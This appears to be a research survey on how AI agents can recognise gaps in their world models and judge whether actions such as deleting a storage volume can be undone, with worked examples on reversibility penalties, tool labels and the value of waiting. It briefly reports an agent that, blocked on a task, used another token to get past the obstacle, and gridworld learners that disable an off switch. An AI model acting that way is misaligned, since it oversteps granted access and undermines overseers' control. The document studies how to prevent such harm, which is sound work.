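An agent's prediction fails most plainly when the agent reaches a state it did not know existed. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a learning algorithm around such discoveries. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, each starting from the same known state. It keeps *value functions*, which estimate how much reward it can still collect from each state and from each action there. The *aware domain* is the set of states on which these functions are defined. The agent knows that these states exist but may not yet know their value. The *unaware domain* contains the states whose existence and value are both unknown to the agent. When the agent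 visits one of these states, it is permanently added to the aware domain.

The agent has no estimates for an unknown state, so when it enters one, it takes the action with the highest average value across the states it knows. At the end of the episode, it adds the new state to those it knows and gives it the average of their values. If three known states have estimates of 9, 6 and 3, the new one starts at 6. The agent then corrects this estimate from experience. The algorithm also adds a bonus of H to any action the agent has not yet tried in a state, which encourages the agent to try it.

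Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent discovers every state within the first √T of T episodes, for example within 100 of 10,000. They also bound its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is of the order

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The last term is the price of starting out unaware. It is no larger than the first only if A is at least H × S, which for ten-step episodes and 100 states means 1,000 actions.

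The proofs assume that every action in every state can lead to every other state with a probability of at least

p = 1 − (δ/3)^(1/(H√T)),

where δ is the failure probability the designer will tolerate. The discovery result follows almost at once, since the chance of missing a particular state for H√T steps is at most (1 − p)^(H√T) = δ/3. With H = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.15, p is about 0.003. For the storage volume, this would mean that even keeping it carries a 0.3% chance of landing in the state where the backups are gone, and that from there any action has a 0.3% chance of bringing them back. An environment like this has no traps.

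Without that assumption, the algorithm still learns of a new state only by reaching it. If the state is "the only backups are gone", the agent discovers it too late for the knowledge to help with this volume, and initially assigns the loss an average value. If the agent can't start over, it loses reward in every later episode, so its regret grows in proportion to T and the bound fails.

A more pessimistic starting value would conflict with the regret proof, which requires the agent's optimistic estimates to stay above the true values. Zhu and colleagues assume a *homeland condition*, under which unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state. Starting at the average therefore meets the proof's requirement, but they show that multiplying the average by any factor below one can violate it. The condition does not limit how bad an unknown state can be, so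 optimism about the unknown makes learning efficient here only because the agent always gets another episode. The method suits a simulator, or states that somebody can reset.

### Signals that arrive before the action

An agent can get a warning that its model may be incomplete, without acting, by comparing the predictions of several models. Designers train the models on the same data from different random starting points, then use each to predict what a proposed action would do. The predictions tend to differ more where the training data was sparse.

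Disagreement between models predicts error less reliably when the action is unusual. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five models of a simulated running cheetah. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the models' prediction error. With random actions, which were less familiar, the correlation was 0.027, so disagreement was almost useless. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports somewhat better results for a robot's world model. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.605 when imagined runs were pooled and 0.419 within a single run, so disagreement was better at identifying bad runs than bad moments within a run.

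Disagreement can become a weaker warning when an agent looks further ahead. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examines Dreamer-type models that predict long sequences of steps without new observations. Predicted sequences that started from an unfamiliar state tended to drift back to familiar regions. Disagreement then fell while the gap between predicted and real outcomes stayed large, and if the familiar region had high rewards, the model also overestimated the return. An agent's predictions far past a deletion could drift in the same way toward the familiar outcome of a finished task. Berger and colleagues call their plots of this drift qualitative observations rather than definitive findings.

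Distance from familiar cases needs no prediction of the outcome. The agent compares the features of its present situation with those of the cases it trained on. In Vakalis's tests on two further families of models, distance alone had rank correlations of 0.521 and 0.140 with error, against 0.776 and 0.417 for disagreement. Adding distance to disagreement with equal weights had helped on the family where Vakalis developed the score, but made the ranking slightly worse on both of the others. Distance also misses cases that look familiar and differ in a respect nobody recorded. A backup volume may have the same size, type and naming pattern as a hundred unused ones. (Some rules turn distance into a formal guarantee, with assumptions of their own.)

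An agent can check an action's preconditions after choosing the action and before carrying it out. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) describes a separate module that operates at this point, receiving the current observation and the agent's intended action. If the module predicts an emergency, it replaces the agent's actions with its own for the next several steps. For a software agent, the check can be a short list of facts to confirm, as in the pause that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose, but it misses anything left off the list.

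Being unable to complete a plan can also be a sign that the agent's model is incomplete. If no permitted sequence of steps reaches the goal, either the goal is unreachable or the model is missing an action or a condition. When its task was blocked, Cursor's agent found another token, which got it past the obstacle without revealing the cause.

An agent can also consult a record of past surprises before it acts. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Pollack and colleagues (2020) argue that designers will never foresee everything, because people invent new things, use systems in different places and ways, and run into several overlooked events at once. The agent therefore always has reason to expect some surprise, and it can use the record to estimate how likely one is.

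Suppose 3 of the last 40 storage operations on a platform had effects the agent did not expect, and that one surprise in a hundred is as bad as losing the only backups. The chance of such a loss per operation is then 0.075 × 0.01 = 0.00075. Inspecting the storage volume was worthwhile when the chance of loss was above about 0.0005, so this record alone would justify an inspection, provided the inspection could reveal the problem. A clean record of the same length is weak evidence that surprises are rare, because an agent with a true surprise rate of 5% would still get through 40 operations without one about 13% of the time. Like Schipper's rule, the record doesn't single out the volume that holds the backups.

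### What recognition has to achieve

Wray and colleagues set eight requirements for an agent that meets events outside its design scope. The agent must survive in settings where one failure may destroy it, which rules out learning by repeated exposure, and it must cope with changes it cannot reverse. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm meets neither of these requirements, since it learns by exposure and its assumptions exclude irreversible changes. The agent must also work with a partial view of its situation, pursue several long-term objectives at once, and change its strategies as the world changes. It must detect an event in time to respond, and respond as fast as the situation demands. It should handle a new situation the first time without giving up its task, and improve after only a few encounters.

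An agent that stopped whenever something looked odd would reduce damage but abandon its task. Wray and colleagues raise the same objection to fallback rules such as sending a drone back to base. Designers must also foresee when a fallback should be triggered. Retreating to familiar states assumes that the way back is open, and long deliberation may take more time than the agent has. Wray and colleagues say some combined methods come close to solving these problems, such as having a robot replan until a time limit and then use a default, but a limit fixed in advance may not suit the emergency.

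Wray and colleagues' own proposal borrows from *appraisal theory*, a psychological account of how people size up a situation before reacting emotionally. The agent would rate its situation on general qualities such as novelty, urgency and how much control it has, and use the ratings to choose how to decide. If the situation is new and urgent, the agent would quickly choose a response that looks safe. If there is no deadline, as when deleting a volume on an unfamiliar platform, it would have time to investigate. Wray and colleagues have not implemented the idea, so their claim that it meets all eight requirements is a hypothesis. The novelty rating would also have to come from signals like those above, so it would miss the same cases they do.

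### When every model omits the same contingency

In *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue that low measured uncertainty can be confidence "conditioned on an impoverished model of what matters". An uncertainty estimate covers the variables in the agent's *task frame*, its representation of what the task involves. If the frame leaves something out, even a well-calibrated estimate doesn't account for it. The position paper includes no experiments, but a small calculation supports its argument.

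Five models of the storage volume could all have only the two original states and put the chance of a test system at 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. Their values for deleting the volume would run from 9.52 down to 9.28, a spread of 0.24. If the volume holds the only live backups, all five values are wrong by about 1,000. A hundred more models with the same two states would agree just as closely.

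Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general form of the problem. They study panels of AI judges that score answers, but the algebra holds for any set of estimates of one quantity. Suppose each of J models makes an error c + u, where all the models share c, each has its own u, and these parts are independent. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

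expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

With five models and Var(u) = 1, disagreement is 0.8 whatever the shared error is. The variance of the average's error is 0.2 if there is no shared error and 9.2 if Var(c) = 9. Adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the outputs unchanged, so no method can determine the shared error from the outputs alone.

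Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, sixteen models reduce error only as much as 1.9 independent ones would, and no number of models does better than two independent ones. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) gave fifteen short cases to sixteen language models, and the models agreed far more than they diverged. On the study's measure of diversity, the whole panel scored below 2, while one model re-run on the same case already scores 1.43.

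Disagreement between models can still be informative when they share much of their error. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested language models that simulate users and found that 58% of the error variance was common to all the simulators. Yet when they estimated how countries differ, the simulators disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one 87% of the time. Disagreement was less useful for judging estimates of absolute levels, probably because 65% of the shared error was the same in every country and so cancelled out only in comparisons. An agent choosing between actions also makes comparisons, but an error about the missing backups would not cancel, because their absence lowers the value of deleting the volume without changing the value of keeping it.

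Signals that survive a shared omission draw on something the models did not supply. For the storage volume they would work as follows.

| Signal | If all five models omit the backups | Outside information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Stays silent | A model whose builders or data included backups |
| Failed prediction | Fires if a harmless check gives a result the models did not expect, such as data written every night | An observation that backups would change |
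| Distance | Fires if the volume or platform looks unfamiliar | Past cases, described by features that set backup volumes apart |
| Missing precondition | Fires if the agent must first confirm what the volume holds | A requirement from someone outside the models |
| Past surprises | Raises the estimated risk of every deletion on the platform | A log kept by someone who could recognise the surprises |

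The precondition is the most dependable of these for a single deletion, because the rule "confirm what the volume holds" doesn't depend on anyone having thought of backups. But the confirmation must come from outside the agent's own predictions.

That answer can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that when there is only one outside reference, noise in it looks exactly like an error shared by all the models, because every model is compared with the same faulty figure. Their remedy is to use two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors, preferably from different mechanisms, such as an exact test and a separate judge. For the volume, these might be a listing of its contents and a reply from the person who set it up. Two language models that had read the same out-of-date documentation would not be independent.

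The agent has to consult them before it deletes anything. Kaur and colleagues warn that decisive action can destroy the evidence of a mistake, and deletion is a clear case. After the deletion, the platform lists no volume, as all five models predicted, and the task counts as complete. The failure becomes apparent only when someone tries to restore a backup.

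## How an agent can tell which actions cannot be undone

An agent would get little done if it consulted two independent references before every step. It needs to save that effort for steps that are hard to undo, so it has to judge how reversible an action is before taking it.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on which earlier states an agent can return to, how much time, effort or money returning takes, and how long it remains possible. A deletion with a 48-hour undo window becomes permanent when the window closes. An agent can easily recreate a deleted volume with the same name and size, but it may be unable to recover the contents.

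### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the way back takes nine steps and γ is 0.99, reachability is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. If γ is 1, time doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Neither version counts other costs of the journey, so an expensive route scores as well as a free one of the same length.

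The simplest penalty for an action is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of the earlier state from the new one. With γ = 1, this penalty hits its maximum as soon as the way back closes, so an agent loses as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the state after the action, b is a *baseline* state to compare it with, and the sum runs over every state x in the set S.

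A room is three cells high and four cells wide, with a crate in the second cell of the middle row. The agent can push the crate but not pull it, so once the crate touches a wall, the agent can't get behind it to push it away. With γ = 1, the agent's position makes no difference, so we only need to count the crate's twelve possible positions.

| Push | Positions the crate can still reach | 1 − R | Relative reachability penalty |
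|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, to the other inner cell | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Up, against the top wall | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Left, against the side wall | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The baseline affects what the agent learns to do. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small gridworlds. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke. A *stepwise* baseline avoided both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step and projects both situations forward to catch delayed effects. In a third gridworld, where the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner, relative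 reachability worked with every baseline, while 1 − R failed with all of them.

The stepwise baseline fits deferral well because it compares acting now with waiting. But by definition it gives waiting a penalty of zero, even when waiting does damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent does nothing.

### Attainable utility

Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and pursued only that goal from then on. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, then

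penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale. The scale can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose there are four auxiliary goals for the crate, one for each inner cell and one for each top corner. Ignoring delays, each is worth 1 while it is attainable and 0 once it is not. Pushing the crate right incurs no penalty. Pushing it up rules out both inner cells, for a scaled penalty of 2/4 = 0.5. Pushing it left rules out the top right corner as well, for a penalty of 0.75. With λ at its default of 0.67, these pushes reduce the agent's reward by 0, 0.34 and 0.50 respectively.

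The formula penalizes gains as well as losses. If the agent expects people to switch it off, disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people want.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The full version passed all five, while an ordinary learner failed three by trapping a crate, bumping into a person and disabling an off switch. Relative reachability failed two, which Turner and colleagues attribute to its baseline and to its penalizing only losses. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, without anyone telling the agent what counted as a side effect. However, the full version planned with a perfect model of its gridworld.

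*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running. It guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is useful for an agent that makes many small mistakes, but an agent can stay within the limit and still make an irreversible deletion.

### Learning from the order of events

Both penalties require the agent to work out what it could do from each state. As Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes, standard reinforcement-learning agents don't have a good enough model for this. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use the order of events in recorded experience instead. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably separates them. The quantity to learn is

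p(x, y) = the probability that x came before y, given that both occurred within w steps of each other.

In recordings of random pushes, the crate would move both ways between the two inner cells, so p would be near 0.5. It would never return from a wall to an inner cell, so p would be 1 for that pair. A classifier can learn these orderings without labels, and the agent then avoids actions whose score passes a threshold. The tests included Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates and can easily get them stuck.

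*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed window w because it misses routes back that take longer than w, and criticizes the use of one threshold for every situation. It instead updates an estimate of reversibility from the agent's experience and adds an explicit rollback operation. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier to detect when the agent is already in an irreversible state, so that it can ask for an intervention. This works for a fallen robot that a person can set upright, but detection comes too late when the agent has deleted a volume.

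A predictable order can also come from habit. If an agent never pushes crates back, it will mistake a reversible push for an irreversible one, which only makes it too careful. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous. Developers routinely create and delete test volumes, so "volume present" and "volume absent" follow each other in both orders in a platform's logs. If the recorded observations leave out what the volumes contained, deletion will look reversible.

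### Classes and scores for software tools

Software agents act through tools with names and documentation, so people can label the tools in advance by whether their actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes.

| Class | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, which the caller can write back alone before any outsider sees or acts on the change |
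| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists, as when the agent discloses a secret |

An action's class can depend on the call's arguments as well as on the tool, and any tool without a label counts as R4. By default, the agent must ask for approval before an action in classes R2 to R4. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools and put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4.

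They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a gate based on these classes would have paused the agent. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have paused the agent for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing, so the classes did not reduce interruptions. The gate would have caught the harmful action in all 29 attack runs where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But the whole difference came from treating web requests as a way for data to leak, so it is little evidence of how well the classes judge reversibility.

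*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates a graded score. For each proposed call, the system looks for a sequence of further calls that would undo it, using relations that a person has written for each tool. Each relation has a weight w between 0 and 1 for that person's confidence in it.

| Relation | Score for the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
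| Another tool partly compensates, with a loss L | w × (1 − L) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks any call that scores below 0.80. If cancelling a booking compensates for making it with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the booking scores 0.81 and goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and the system blocks it. These numbers are the author's judgments about recovery, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean an 81% chance that the undo will work.

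Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on the airline tasks, but fell by 0.24 for one model on the retail tasks. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately request.

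The search for a way back may not have caused the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, the full system raised the reward by 0.080. Another version accepted only exact reversals, and because the airline tools had none on record, it refused nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087. The small difference could be chance, but the result gives no evidence that using the scores worked better than refusing almost every change. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented.

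### What an agent can roll back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's *epistemic state*, meaning its context and beliefs, from the *world state*, meaning what its actions have changed outside it. An agent can always roll back its context by cutting off the later part, but it can undo changes to the world only as far as its past actions allow. They therefore divide actions into four classes: those that change nothing outside the agent, those with an exact inverse, those that the agent can only compensate for, and those with no remedy.

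The tests used tasks where the user changes the request partway through. The algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates for what it can, and plans again. A separate model, scoring the results from 1 to 5, gave the algorithm 3.07 and starting over 3.17. The algorithm discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. The tools were simulated and labelled in advance by whether their actions could be undone or compensated for, so the tests don't show whether an agent could have worked this out itself.

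Zhai and colleagues define the *reversibility ratio* as the share of the available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. They claim that with a ratio of ρ, at least (1 − ρ) × n of n actions can be expected to have unavoidable costs. This does not follow in general, because an agent doesn't use its tools equally often. An agent with eight reversible tools and two irreversible ones might never use the irreversible ones, or might use one at every step. The paper's advice to rearrange work so that irreversible steps come late is more useful, because it gives the user more time to correct the request.

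Rolling back an agent's context to a point before an irreversible action can make matters worse, because it removes the record of that action. An agent that has deleted a volume, for example, may then plan as if the volume were still there. The algorithm avoids this by giving the planner the current state of the world along with the shortened context.

### An undo that depends on what the action destroys

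All these methods judge reversibility with a model of the world, so they can be wrong if the model is incomplete. Suppose an agent knows that a volume has a backup but not that the platform stores the backup on the same volume, as happened at PocketOS. In the agent's model, deleting the volume removes only the data, which can be restored from the backup. The agent would therefore judge the deletion reversible, even though it would also remove the backup.

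| | Agent's model | Actual platform |
|---|---:|---:|
| States within reach before deletion | 4 | 3 |
| States within reach after deletion | 4 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent has the right states but is missing a link between them, so the calculated penalty is zero. Attainable utility fails in the same way. If the auxiliary goals are "the data is available" and "a backup exists", the agent expects to be able to achieve both after deletion.

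POLAR could make this mistake too. Suppose someone writes a relation for it that marks deletion as reversible while a backup exists, with a weight of 0.99. The system checks this condition against the state before the deletion, when the backup still exists. The call therefore scores 0.99 and goes ahead, destroying the backup on which the score depended. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can wrongly approve a call when its records include a way to undo an action but omit an irreversible effect.

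If the agent's model has no variable for backups, adding random auxiliary goals doesn't help. Each goal assigns values to states in that model, and those states are the same whether or not the backups exist. Turner and colleagues found that random goals can protect a goal nobody specified, but their gridworld states included the crates and people that mattered.

A related problem affects the version of relative reachability that Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, which learns routes from the agent's experience. It treats every state as unreachable from every other until the agent has found a route. This makes the agent cautious about familiar states, because it counts a state as lost if it knows no way back. But a state the agent has never discovered counts as unreachable both before and after the action, so losing it adds nothing to the penalty.

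People also leave out the conditions under which an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi had classed a Git commit as restorable because a documented command reverses it. When they tried the command in the middle of a merge, it restored the files but not Git's record of the pending merge. An undo can also destroy later work even if it restores the earlier state exactly. When they created a database table and then undid this by deleting it, the database returned to its original state, but a row that someone else had added in the meantime was lost.

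How much doubt about an undo is acceptable depends on how much would be lost if it failed. In the three-state example of the storage volume, live backups had a probability of 0.02 and losing them had a payoff of −1,000. Suppose the agent can try to restore them, and the attempt fails with probability q but otherwise brings the payoff in that state back to 0. Deleting the volume then has an expected value of 9.2 − 20q, compared with 8.7 for inspecting first. Deleting is better only if q is below about 0.025, so the agent must be more than 97% sure that the restore would work.

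### Labels from designers and labels from agents

A tool's designer often knows better than the agent what the tool does. An agent can't tell from the name "delete volume" whether the platform keeps a copy for two days, but the people who built the platform can look it up. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, lets designers attach hints that a tool is read-only, is destructive or interacts with the outside world. The standard warns against relying on hints from an untrusted source, and the hints don't include how to undo an action or how long that remains possible.

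Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of them. In 20 cases, the hints would have let a call through where the draft label required approval, and in 41 cases the reverse. Ten tools they had classed as irreversible had hints marking them as read-only. But neither set of labels is reliable enough to check the other against. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. Of the 31 tools with the draft label "restorable", he kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to a more cautious one.

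A designer also can't know how each customer will use a tool. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor. No single label for "close tab" would be right in all these cases. Similarly, the designer of a command that deletes a volume doesn't know whether a customer has another copy of the contents.

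An agent can look at the particular case, but it may overlook things that the designer knows. During Sufi's review, the AI system suggested "no effect" for a browser search tool because it had missed an option for naming an output file. An agent may also accept a label too easily when that label lets it finish its task. It therefore makes sense to let the agent make a label stricter on its own judgment but require outside evidence before it relaxes one.

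Waghmare and Sufi's scheme partly works this way. An operator can lower an action to "restorable" by specifying what to save beforehand and how to restore it. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. If it can't, the stricter class applies. This check doesn't establish that the copy is complete or will survive the action. Before deleting a storage volume, the operator would also have to store the copy somewhere the deletion cannot reach and test that it can be restored.

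## When waiting is worth more than acting now

An agent that knows it cannot undo an action still has to decide whether to wait. If it never deletes a volume, it avoids destroying a backup but can't finish a cleanup. Ordinary planning can already weigh a delay against what the agent might learn in the meantime, and it does this well if the agent's model includes whatever the delay could reveal.

### How a planner values information

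A planner often can't observe the true state directly, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation. The standard formal version is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Its model specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each observation is in each state. Let b be the current belief, r(b, a) the expected immediate reward of action a, and b′ the belief after taking a and observing o. The value of the best plan from b is

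V(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations and γ discounts later rewards. Waiting and inspecting are ordinary actions in this formula. They earn little at once, but they can still be the best choice because the planner chooses better afterwards, and V(b′) includes that improvement. A *Bayes-adaptive* planner uses the same formula when it is also unsure how the world works. It treats the unknown probabilities, such as how often a volume with no recent activity is still in use, as part of the hidden state.

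For a single choice, the calculation reduces to

net value of waiting = expected value of choosing after learning − value of the best choice now − cost of delay.

In the two-state version of the storage volume example, an agent that learns the state deletes the volume if it is unused and keeps it otherwise. This policy is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Deleting now is worth 9.4, and inspecting first subtracts 1 from the payoff, so the net value of waiting is 9.9 − 9.4 − 1 = −0.5.

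The gain from learning, here 0.5, depends on how close deleting and keeping are in expected value. If p is the chance of a test system, the gain is 50p when p is below one in six and 10 × (1 − p) when p is above that. It peaks at about 8.3, where the two options are equally good. A planner that is nearly certain therefore expects to gain little from waiting, even if it is certain only because its model leaves something out.

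Some delays reduce the payoff so much that no information could justify them. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (De Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives the example of a firm that bets on one of two technologies and earns 5 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong. Waiting multiplies the payoff by a factor δ. A firm that picks at random today expects to earn 4 whichever technology is better, while a firm that waits earns at most 5δ. If δ is below 4/5, waiting is a mistake whatever the firm might learn.

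The same argument limits how much payoff the agent should give up to inspect the volume. In the two-state model, the limit is about 8.3, whatever the value of p. Adding a state in which deletion loses 1,000 raises the limit only to 9.9, and no loss, however large, raises it above 10. The agent can always keep the volume for a payoff of 0, so the most it can gain from a check is the 10 that a successful deletion is worth. A larger potential loss justifies a check at a smaller risk, but it hardly changes how much the agent should give up for one.

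### Quasi-option value

In environmental economics, the idea that waiting before an irreversible step has value comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper that Claude Henry published the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) derives this value for a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The first-period benefit is B₁(1) with development and B₁(0) without it. The second-period benefit is B₂(1, θ) with development and B₂(0, θ) without it, where θ is unknown until the second period starts.

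1. If the owner develops now, the land stays developed. The expected value is B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].
2. If the owner preserves now and decides again once θ is known, the expected value is B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].
3. An owner who ignores the chance to learn replaces the future benefits with their averages. Preserving now then appears to be worth B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.
4. The *quasi-option value* is the difference between the values in steps 2 and 3:

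E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

This difference is never negative, because an owner who knows θ can always make the choice that looked best on average, and can sometimes make a better one. An owner who doesn't mind risk, and cares only about the average outcome, has the same reason to wait.

Suppose a colleague will publish a list tomorrow of the volumes that test systems use, and deleting the volume today saves s in storage fees. Deleting today is worth 9.4 + s and waiting for the list is worth 9.9, so the agent should wait if s is less than 0.5. If an agent ignores the list, it values waiting at 9.4 and deletes today to save even the smallest fee.

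Fisher argues that quasi-option value is the same as the value of an option to postpone in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's investment theory. The two are equal only if waiting would be at least as good as acting even with nothing to learn. If s is 0.3, the list is worth 0.5 to an agent that waits, but permission to wait is worth only 0.2, because the agent could instead make a deletion worth 9.7. If s is 1, permission to wait is worth nothing. Designers who want to know what deferral adds need the smaller value, that of permission to wait.

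All of this assumes that information arrives whether or not the agent acts, as the colleague's list does. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this *independent learning*. If the agent could learn only by acting, waiting would bring no information and would have no quasi-option value.

*The Learning Trap* objects to agents that fall back on a default whenever they cannot compare their options. In its simulation, an agent that picked freely among eleven incomparable options eventually narrowed them to one, because acting showed it new considerations. An agent that kept to its default never narrowed them. This result counts against waiting passively, but it is a weak argument for trying irreversible actions. An agent can discover many new considerations without finding the one that would change its choice, and an agent that deletes a storage volume to learn what it held learns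 this too late to keep the data.

A partial action can sometimes provide the missing information more safely. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the standard conclusions change when development can be partial. An agent has a partial option of this kind when it can detach a volume for a day before deleting it.

### What the planner cannot foresee

Both terms of the quasi-option value are averages over the states in the agent's model, so a possibility outside the model affects neither. In the two-state model, the gain from learning is 0.5 whether the loss from deleting live backups would be 100 or 1,000,000. Suppose the agent could also read the platform's documentation, which would reduce its payoff by a further 1. It would learn that the volume may hold backups, but it doesn't expect to find anything there that would help it tell "unused" from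 "in use by a test system", so it calculates that reading is worth −1.

Neither longer planning nor a Bayes-adaptive model helps, because the planner still derives possible observations and their consequences from the same hypotheses. A good fallback theory isn't enough either, because it guides the agent only after a surprise. Halpern and colleagues give their agent a *conditional probability system*, which specifies what it would believe after any observation, including those it thought impossible. Such an agent could be ready to adopt an accurate model of backups as soon as it saw evidence of them and still see no reason to look for that evidence.

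A planner sometimes avoids the loss by luck. If it puts the chance of a test system at 0.03, it inspects to resolve that doubt and may notice data written every night, which its model did not include.

### A break-even for omitted contingencies

To value a search for a contingency it cannot name, the agent needs estimates from outside its list of states. Let q be the chance that an omitted contingency applies, L the loss from deleting the volume if it does, and d the chance that a review would find it. The review, including the inspection for a test system, reduces the agent's payoff by 1. If the review finds the contingency, the agent keeps the volume. If the review finds nothing because the model is complete, the agent acts on the inspection result. If the review misses an omitted contingency, the agent deletes the volume.

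| Case | Probability | Delete now | Review first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing relevant is missing | 1 − q | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Something is missing and the review finds it | q × d | −L | −1 |
| Something is missing and the review misses it | q × (1 − d) | −L | −L − 1 |

Reviewing loses 0.5 in the first case, gains L − 1 in the second and loses 1 in the third. Its advantage over deleting now is

−0.5(1 − q) + q(dL − 1) = q(dL − 0.5) − 0.5.

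This is positive if dL is above 0.5 and

q > 0.5 / (dL − 0.5).

With d = 0.5, the break-even q is about 0.001 for L = 1,000 and about 0.01 for L = 100. If d is 0, the agent has no chance of finding what it has missed by waiting, so it only loses from the delay. The advantage of waiting is then −0.5 − 0.5q, which is negative for any q and L.

The agent can also keep the volume without reviewing it. That is worth 0, so the review also has to beat 0.

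| L | d | Review beats deleting now if q is above | Keeping beats review if q is above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0098 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

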